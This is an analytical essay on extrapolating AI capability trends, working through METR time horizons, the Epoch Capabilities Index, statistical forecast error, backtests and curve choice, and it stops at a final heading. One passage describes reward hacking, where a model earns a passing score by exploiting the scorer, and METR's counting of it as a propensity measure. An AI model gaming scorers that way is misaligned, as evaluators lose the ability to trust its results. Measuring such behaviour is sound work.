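# Can short-run trends in AI capability and risk be extrapolated?

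## What is being extrapolated, and from how much data

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast a quantity has changed and predicting its later values by assuming that the rate will continue. In the study of AI, the quantity is usually an indicator, a number that researchers track to stand for something they cannot observe directly, such as the capability of AI models, their misuse or the risk they pose. Most of these indicators go back only a few years. The two best known have risen faster since 2024 than before, so forecasters have to decide whether the recent pace or the longer record is the better guide.

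The estimated growth rate of AI capability depends on how far back the data go. The main indicator used by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the time horizon grows exponentially, it doubles over a fixed period, called the doubling time. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon: 196.5 days on data since 2019, 131 days on data since 2023, and 89 days on data since 2024.

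Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR placed at 320 minutes. If the doubling time is *d* days, the forecast for *t* days later is 320 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes.

| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 19 hours | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours | about 255 hours |
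| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks. Sixteen hundred is most of a working year.

The starting score matters much less over that distance, even though METR knows it only roughly. The interval around Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. An error in the starting score multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while a difference in doubling time compounds. Forecasts from the fastest and slowest rates in the table differ by a factor of 4.8 after one year and a factor of 23 after two. After about eleven months, that difference exceeds the whole interval on the starting score, and the forecaster's choice of which years to include matters more than the uncertainty in the latest model's score.

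The *window* is the period whose data are used to estimate the rate. The *forecast distance* is how far a forecast extends past the end of the window. A trend shows *persistence* if the rate estimated in one window also describes later data not used in the estimate. METR's three rates cannot show persistence by themselves, because each one summarises the data used to estimate it.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making this choice. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. There were hints of faster growth in recent models, so she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at around 40. Her forecast gave the recent window some weight, but not much, since the since-2024 rate that METR published later that month implies a horizon of more than 90 hours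 before the end of the year.

The windows also contain very different amounts of data. METR measured 11 state-of-the-art models on its new set of tasks and reused the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for the years before 2023. It gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the rate since 2023 but none for the rate since 2024. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six data points. METR computes its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the rate might have differed with other tasks but don't measure whether 2027 will resemble 2025.

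### How METR obtains a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt timed tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or failure.

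For each agent the researchers next fit a curve of success against task length:

*p*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. The researchers then plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

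Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an independent statistical study, that the curve-fitting does not use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do anything a person can do in two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who were timed had no background on each task, so METR advises comparing the times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone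 who already knows the project.

Few of the longest tasks have human timings. The January suite had 228 tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that were eight hours or longer. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks across the whole suite that use an expert's value in place of a valid human timing. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Every forecast in the table above exceeds that limit, even the one-year forecast at the slowest rate, so the suite that produced the three rates could not reliably check any of these forecasts.

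METR has since extended it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A long horizon on automatically scored software tasks is weak evidence of how well models do that kind of work.

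Uncertainty in the human timings affects the doubling time less than it affects the horizons. If the suite's tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the line barely changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted their slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too.

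Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with its human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. METR scored GPT-4 at under 4 minutes, near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, above it. Models crossed this stretch during the two shorter windows, which may explain some of the fast growth in those windows. Nguyen and Fithian do not draw this conclusion, and they do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

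### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other widely used indicator, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score, estimated from results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while strong recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a much easier reasoning test.

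Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, but an old benchmark and a new one can be placed on the same scale if some models have results on both, because those results show how much harder the new one is.

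The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes no prediction. The published index fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the index combines so many tests, an ECI score can be interpreted only by comparison with other ECI scores, whereas a time horizon is measured in minutes and hours.

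### Straight lines and exponentials

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Both trends can describe the same progress, because the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of a time horizon, so adding a fixed number of ECI points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor. For models that had both measures, Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

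Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is very close to METR's rate since 2023 for the 50% horizon. The conversion is approximate. Ho and colleagues, using an earlier scale and period, put the doubling time at about five months in their main text and about four in a footnote.

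Choosing a scale is harder for percentages because they can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Extrapolating this as a doubling every seven months gives 92% for May 2027 and more than 100% soon after, while extrapolating it as a gain of 23 points every seven months gives 69% for May 2027.

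### Record-setting models and breaks in the trend

Epoch's figure of 14 points a year is the slope of a *frontier series*, the sequence of models that each set a new record on release, so weaker models don't affect it. Which models belong to the series depends on the indicator. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but it never held the ECI record because Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, had scored three points higher.

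A frontier series contains few data points. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, between September 2024 and June 2026. The rate of improvement from one record to the next varies widely. The ECI rose at a rate of 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1, two OpenAI models released about three months apart, and at 7 points a year from o1 to the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

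A *break* is a date at which the level or the slope of a trend changes. A *level jump* is a one-off rise, after which the old rate of progress resumes. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate itself. The two can lead to very different forecasts, as the arrival of reasoning models shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. This was about five points above what the trend for non-reasoning models would have given, which Epoch AI measures at 6 points a year. If this had been only a level jump, and progress had continued at 6 points a year, the record would have been near 147 in June 2026. A slope of 14 points a year gives 161, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could hardly tell which case applied, because only two reasoning models had set records. The close match in 2026 does not test whether the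 trend persisted, because Epoch AI estimated the 14-point slope from these same models.

A more recent claim of a slope change concerns only Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The period of faster growth is about a year long. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the wider conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

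### Capability, propensity and occurrence

The time horizon, the ECI and OpenAI's success rates are all indicators of *capability* (what a model can do), although OpenAI's rates come from the company's own research work rather than a test. Forecasts of risk also use indicators of *propensity* (what a model tends to do) and *occurrence* (what people have recorded in the world).

One set of test runs can measure both capability and propensity. METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. How many tasks the model completes properly measures capability, and how often it cheats measures propensity. The Indian Express mentions hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents earlier in 2026, and a yearly count of such incidents would be an occurrence indicator.

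These quantities can change independently. A developer may train a model to cheat less while its capability grows, and the number of reported incidents can rise because more people use AI agents or more victims come forward, even if the models stay the same. A doubling time for capability is therefore not an estimate of how fast incidents will increase.

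## What theory and controlled experiments say about short windows

Short windows give uncertain rates even when the underlying trend is perfectly steady. Suppose *n* models come out during a window of length *L*, and each model's score is a point on a straight line plus an independent random error with variance *s*². For time horizons, the score here is the logarithm of the horizon. The slope of the best-fitting line then has variance

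Var(slope) = *s*² / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

where *t*ᵢ is the release date of model *i* and *t̄* is the average date. The denominator is *n* times the variance of the dates. For evenly spaced dates that variance is about *L*²/12, which gives

Var(slope) ≈ 12*s*² / (*nL*²)

If developers keep releasing models at the same pace, halving the window halves both *n* and *L*, so the variance of the slope rises by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8 and its standard error by a factor of about 2.8.

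Suppose the true rate is three doublings a year (a doubling time of 122 days), a new model comes out every two months, and the typical error in its score is half a doubling. Errors of that size would give an interval roughly as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, which spans about two doublings.

| Window | Models | Standard error (doublings a year) | 95% range of the estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
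| 4 years | 24 | 0.09 | 115 to 129 days |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.25 | 105 to 145 days |
| 1 year | 6 | 0.71 | 83 to 226 days |

With one year of data, a forecaster could get any of METR's three published doubling times (89, 131 and 196.5 days) even if the true rate hadn't changed. With two years of data, chance alone would rarely produce an estimate of 89 days if the true doubling time were 122. METR's since-2024 window was about two years long, so on these assumptions the speed-up is unlikely to be only noise.

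These assumptions are generous, though, because METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the errors are not independent. An error that grows with capability biases the slope of the trend line, and adding more models doesn't remove that bias.

### When shocks accumulate

The regression formula also treats every departure from the trend line as temporary, so one model scoring above the line is no reason to expect the next one to. In technology, departures often last, because once a developer finds a better training method, later models keep the benefit.

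Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which such gains last, the random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the indicator, μ is the average change per step (the drift), and *n*ₜ is a random shock with variance *K*². Each shock permanently shifts the level of the series, so a level jump is one large shock.

To forecast *t* steps ahead, a forecaster averages the last *m* changes and adds *t* times that average to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each of the *t* future shocks adds *K*² to the variance, for a total of *tK*². The average of *m* past changes also misses the true drift, with variance *K*²/*m*, and projecting it over *t* steps multiplies that variance by *t*². Together:

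error variance = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

| Past steps used | Forecast 5 steps ahead | Forecast 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5 | 10 *K*² | 100 *K*² |
| *m* = 20 | 6.25 *K*² | 40 *K*² |

Extending the history from five steps to twenty reduces the variance of a five-step forecast by a little over a third and that of a twenty-step forecast by 60%. Error in the estimated rate and random variation in the future steps contribute equally when the forecast distance equals the length of the window. Beyond that distance, error in the rate contributes more. It accounts for 80% of the variance when someone uses five steps to forecast twenty.

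A forecaster usually has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond show that this increases the expected squared error, relative to the estimated *K*², by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The increase is 12% when *m* = 20 and 100% when *m* = 5.

Under this model, testing more AI systems within the same window doesn't help much. The average of a run of changes is just the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the values in between add no information about the drift. Halving the window only doubles the variance of the estimated rate, instead of multiplying it by eight, but the forecaster can reduce that variance only by waiting. A few years of AI data can hardly show which of the two statistical models is closer to the truth. Farmer and Lafond's own series often had only 15 or 20 points, and they judged most of the series too short for the standard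 statistical test to distinguish the two.

### How trends in other technologies held up

A *backtest* fits a trend to only the early part of a dataset and scores its predictions against the rest. Farmer and Lafond ran one on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts.

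The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Persistent shocks make short windows especially misleading because a run of fast years looks just like a higher long-run rate of progress.

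Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 steps to 16, roughly as they should if each technology's rate had stayed constant. Some technologies went through breaks, but these weren't frequent or large enough to make old data harmful. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data.

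Farmer and Lafond's backtest probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it was, which is a reason for caution in applying its results to AI. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

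Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the sample, *K*, the size of a typical one-year shock, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, with both measured in natural logarithms. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by 0.84 a year and a *K* of 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by 1.9 a year, which is far outside the range of the data. If the same relation held there, a typical one-year shock would multiply or divide the horizon by more than four. This is only a rough guide to how wide a forecaster's range should be, because horizons and costs are different quantities.

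An earlier backtest, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. A model combining the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison.

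Using data up to 2009, they predicted that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of about five.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially, and under exponential growth the two laws make the same prediction. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. Something similar probably applies to AI forecasts based on computing power or spending. As long as those inputs grow exponentially, such a forecast will look much like an extrapolation over time, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation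 of either. The two forecasts will diverge if input growth slows.

Forecasters can guard against a slowdown by damping the trend, which means shrinking the assumed growth a little at each step. With a damping factor φ between 0 and 1, the forecast becomes

*y* + μ(φ + φ² + … + φᵗ)

With a starting horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days and a φ of 0.8 per year, the two-year forecast is about 86 hours, compared with 255 hours without damping. Large public forecasting competitions have run since the early 1980s, mostly on business and economic series. Methods with damped trends have generally done well in them, because extending a recent trend in full tends to overshoot further ahead. Some damping is therefore a sensible default, but these results don't establish what φ should be for AI, where growth has been far faster and could also speed up.

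### Different curves through the same points

The shape of the curve may be unknown as well as its rate. An exponential has a constant growth rate. A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling *C*, has a growth rate proportional to 1 − *y*/*C*, where *y* is its current level. At 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% below the initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is only 10% below. A faster-than-exponential curve has a growth rate that rises with *y*, for example in proportion to *y*^ε for some small positive ε.

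The table compares the three curves, which today have the same level and the same doubling time of 4.5 months. The logistic curve's ceiling is ten times today's level. The faster curve has ε = 0.39, so its growth rate rises by about 31% each time its level doubles.

| | 9 months ago | Today | In 9 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.23 | 1 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Exponential | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
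| Faster than exponential | 0.33 | 1 | 7.4 | infinite after 16.7 months |

Nine months ago, the faster curve was less than half a doubling above the exponential, and the logistic curve was even closer. With errors of half a doubling per model, a handful of scores from those nine months could not distinguish the three curves. In another eighteen months, the curves would be far apart. Researchers have compared such curves on real AI data, but the fit within a short window is weak evidence of which curve is right.

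An extrapolation from a long record can still be wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to two thousand years of world population data that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population was still finite a month before that date, when Li, Gao and colleagues wrote *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

Li and colleagues work out how much data an observer needs to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady growth the average waiting time stays constant. Under acceleration, every improvement makes the next arrive sooner. The observer sees the first *n* waiting times and then decides once between the two, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. When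 the speed-up per improvement is small, the number needed is approximately

*n* ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. The evidence grows with the cube of *n*, because later waiting times depart further from the steady pattern as well as being more numerous. The same cube is behind the factor of eight for a regression slope.

The table above uses Li and colleagues' illustrative values, a 4.5-month doubling time and ε = 0.39. The last column shows how much time would then remain before capability became infinite in the model.

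| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time to a decision | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When progress comes in large steps, an observer needs only a few of them to detect acceleration, but has to wait a long time for them, and most of the acceleration is over by then.

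Real observers would need more data than this calculation implies, because it assumes they know the steady rate in advance and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that observers who have to estimate the steady rate need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak, no fixed amount of data is enough. The result also doesn't cover an acceleration that begins at an unknown date or an observer who checks again after every release.

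Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models were about two ECI points apart on average, or a little under half a doubling of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb. That step size falls between the 10% and doubling rows, where even the ideal observer needs between 9 and 30 improvements. The comparison is loose because a record is not the same as an improvement in this model, but it suggests that 13 records are at best borderline for detecting acceleration.

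The shape of the curve can also depend on a detail you can't see in any short window. In a version of the model where improvements take a fixed time to deploy before they speed up research, capability never becomes infinite, however short the delay, though it still grows faster than exponentially. Li and colleagues present all these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts of AI development.

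### Windows and break dates chosen from the data

Forecasters tend to study a window because growth in it was fast, which biases their estimates upward. Suppose the true rate is three doublings a year throughout, and a forecaster measures it separately in each of five years with the standard error of 0.71 from the first table. The fastest of the five estimates will on average be about 1.16 standard errors too high, which puts it at 3.8 doublings a year. A forecaster who uses that estimate will report a doubling time of about 95 days when the true one is 122, and the next year will most likely look like a slowdown.

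The bias is larger when progress comes in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the best available electronic components year by year. It looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted a year as an advance if the best available component improved by more than about 26%. Of the resulting episodes, 77.8% lasted a single year.

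M'Hamdi and Jeong then took all 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the initial gain accounted for 79.3% of the improvement (in logarithms). With that split, the first year's gain is nearly eight times the average gain in each of the next two years, so extrapolating from the first year would have greatly overestimated later gains. Part of this difference comes from how the windows were selected, since a window that must begin with a large gain will usually have smaller ones after it, but a forecaster who starts a window at a breakthrough makes the same selection.

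M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances across 204 capabilities, and found that adding information about products and manufacturers did not improve on forecasts from the frontier's own history alone. Their data are yearly and describe electronic parts on sale, so they can't show how long bursts last in AI. Epoch AI's record series has at least one similar case, a fast rise up to o1 followed by a much slower one.

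One remedy is to give the recent rate only part of the weight. Suppose the true rate differs from its long-run average by about half a doubling a year in a typical period. A one-year estimate with a standard error of 0.71 then deserves a weight of

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.71²) ≈ 1/3

If the long-run rate is three doublings a year and the latest year shows four, the best estimate is about 3.3. With two years of data, the standard error falls to 0.25, so the weight on the recent rate rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 3.8. Cotra made a similar compromise when she raised her forecast partway towards the recent pace. The hard part is estimating how much true rates vary, because the AI record contains so few separate periods.

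Choosing a break date raises the same problem. Suppose the slope never changed. If a forecaster names one date in advance and tests for a change there at the 5% level, the test will find a false break one time in twenty. If the forecaster tests ten dates and keeps the one with the strongest result, the chance of a false break would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

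A fair test therefore has to include the search for a break date. The forecaster can simulate many series with no break and record the strongest apparent break in each. The break in the real data should count only if it is stronger than 95% of the simulated ones. Farmer and Lafond used simulated copies of their data for a related reason. Their forecasts overlapped, so the usual significance tests did not apply.

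The ordinary test for a break is enough if the date comes from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, and the forecaster would have chosen it whatever the scores looked like. Data that arrive after someone has announced a break can also test it without correction. For example, models that Anthropic releases from now on will be fairer evidence about the slope change that METR dates to October 2025 than the models that led METR to propose it.

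### Forecasts across a change of conditions

A forecasting method can pass careful tests and still fail when conditions change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied this in small neural networks, where a researcher can watch the same ability develop hundreds of times. The main evidence of this failure comes from 466 training runs that show grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. Howe built forecasters that monitored signals inside the network and raised an alarm before it began to get new examples right.

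This worked on new runs of the same kind, where the best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, about 60% of the delay before the change. Howe then applied forecasters fitted on ordinary runs to runs with altered training, where the change came much earlier or later. One that relied on the size of the network's weights no longer gave any warning, and the forecaster that had done best on ordinary runs also failed. Fitted alarm thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction. A forecaster that included limits derived from earlier work on why grokking happens still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the altered training.

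Howe's second set of experiments, on small language models, shows how a rule can seem reliable until the pace of training changes. In 30 runs differing only in their random starting point, a particular internal circuit formed about 975 steps before the model learned to copy repeated sequences. A rule that assumed this fixed gap was right for 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 in a new artificial language. Neither change had affected the pace of training. When Howe then halved the learning rate, the gap grew 2.27-fold. A proportional rule, in which the model learns to copy after about 1.19 times as many steps as the circuit takes to form, fitted all 80 usable runs and was right for five out of five further ones.

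Howe's results come from very small models and measure time in steps within a training run, not calendar years, so they don't show how long an AI trend will last. But they show that intervals with a good record under one set of conditions may be useless under another, and that several successful tests provide little assurance if none of them varied the condition that matters. AI forecasters face this problem whenever developers change how they train models, and they have only one history to calibrate on.

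Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how language models forecast growth that later reverses. They simulated 50 epidemics in which daily infections rose exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models received 60 steps of the rise as plain numbers, with no hint that they described a disease, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored the whole distribution by its distance from the outcome.

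More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ECI score and accuracy across 27 models (interval −0.83 to −0.26). In a control experiment where the series grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61 across 30 models. (An appendix reports no correlation for the control, which conflicts with the main text, but stronger models did not do worse in either account.) Merrill and colleagues attribute the failure to the upper end of the forecasts. Stronger models recognised the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved.

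When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it followed the trend even though its written reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise prices. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues picked that case, along with Covid-19 and the American housing bubble, because they knew the growth had ended. Their measles data avoid this selection by covering 1,339 seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe. Stronger models' skill at spotting growth made their forecasts more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate 16 weeks ahead. The correlation between model strength and accuracy was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.42 at 16 weeks.

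This result depends heavily on the scoring method. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, where 90% should have, so most of the forecasts were too low. Stronger models did better in this respect. Their average scores were worse because their overshoots were enormous, and scoring on raw case counts penalizes a forecast 100 times too high far more than one 100 times too low. When the researchers asked only whether cases would exceed a given threshold, stronger models did better at every threshold tried. AI forecasters usually work with logarithms, which weight errors in the two directions about equally, so the penalty for following an exponential too far would be much smaller.

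Merrill and colleagues also did not test exponential growth that continues. Models that strongly extrapolate recent growth might well do best there, so the experiments show how much error results from missing a reversal, but not how likely a reversal is. Epidemics slow down for known reasons, such as having fewer people left to infect. Forecasters would need comparable evidence about what limits AI progress, and a short run of scores does not provide it.

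## Backtests on past capability data

Good data on AI capability cover only a few years, which limits what a backtest can establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight curves on four series of capability scores.

### Eight curves on four indicators

Two of the indicators were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two from results on individual questions, using an S-shaped model like the one behind the ECI. One combined several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The other used WeirdML V2, which gives an AI model five attempts, without external tools, to submit working code for a machine-learning problem.

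| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a single break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
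| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The time horizon is already in logarithms, so a straight line means exponential growth and the exponential curve means even faster growth. Only the curves made of two lines could show a slowdown, and none of the eight curves levels off gradually. The comparison therefore can't show whether capability is approaching a ceiling.

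Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can affect the apparent rate of progress. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by carrying each record forward until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. Drawing a line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

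The researchers tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added the next observation to the training data and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that every curve was fitted to at least four or five points. The researchers measured errors over five forecast ranges, from the next observation alone to everything within 12 months. They chose in advance to rank the curves by the six-month error, the square root of the average squared error.

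Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few models. It removed one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of a daily series, and ranked the curves again after each removal. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, one removal is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve could join because of a single model. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and not a formal test.

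Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each indicator, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

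On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated their training on tasks like these, which give a model few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

Three of the four indicators show an acceleration, but this is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it may seem. The three cover many of the same models, and the benchmark collection that Ho and colleagues used for the ECI's method includes several of the tests in the maths index. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Developers can use such checks in training, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

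The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, which an expanding window cannot remove. Epoch AI chose its candidates in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for a type of model that no developer had yet released.

### What a six-month test leaves open

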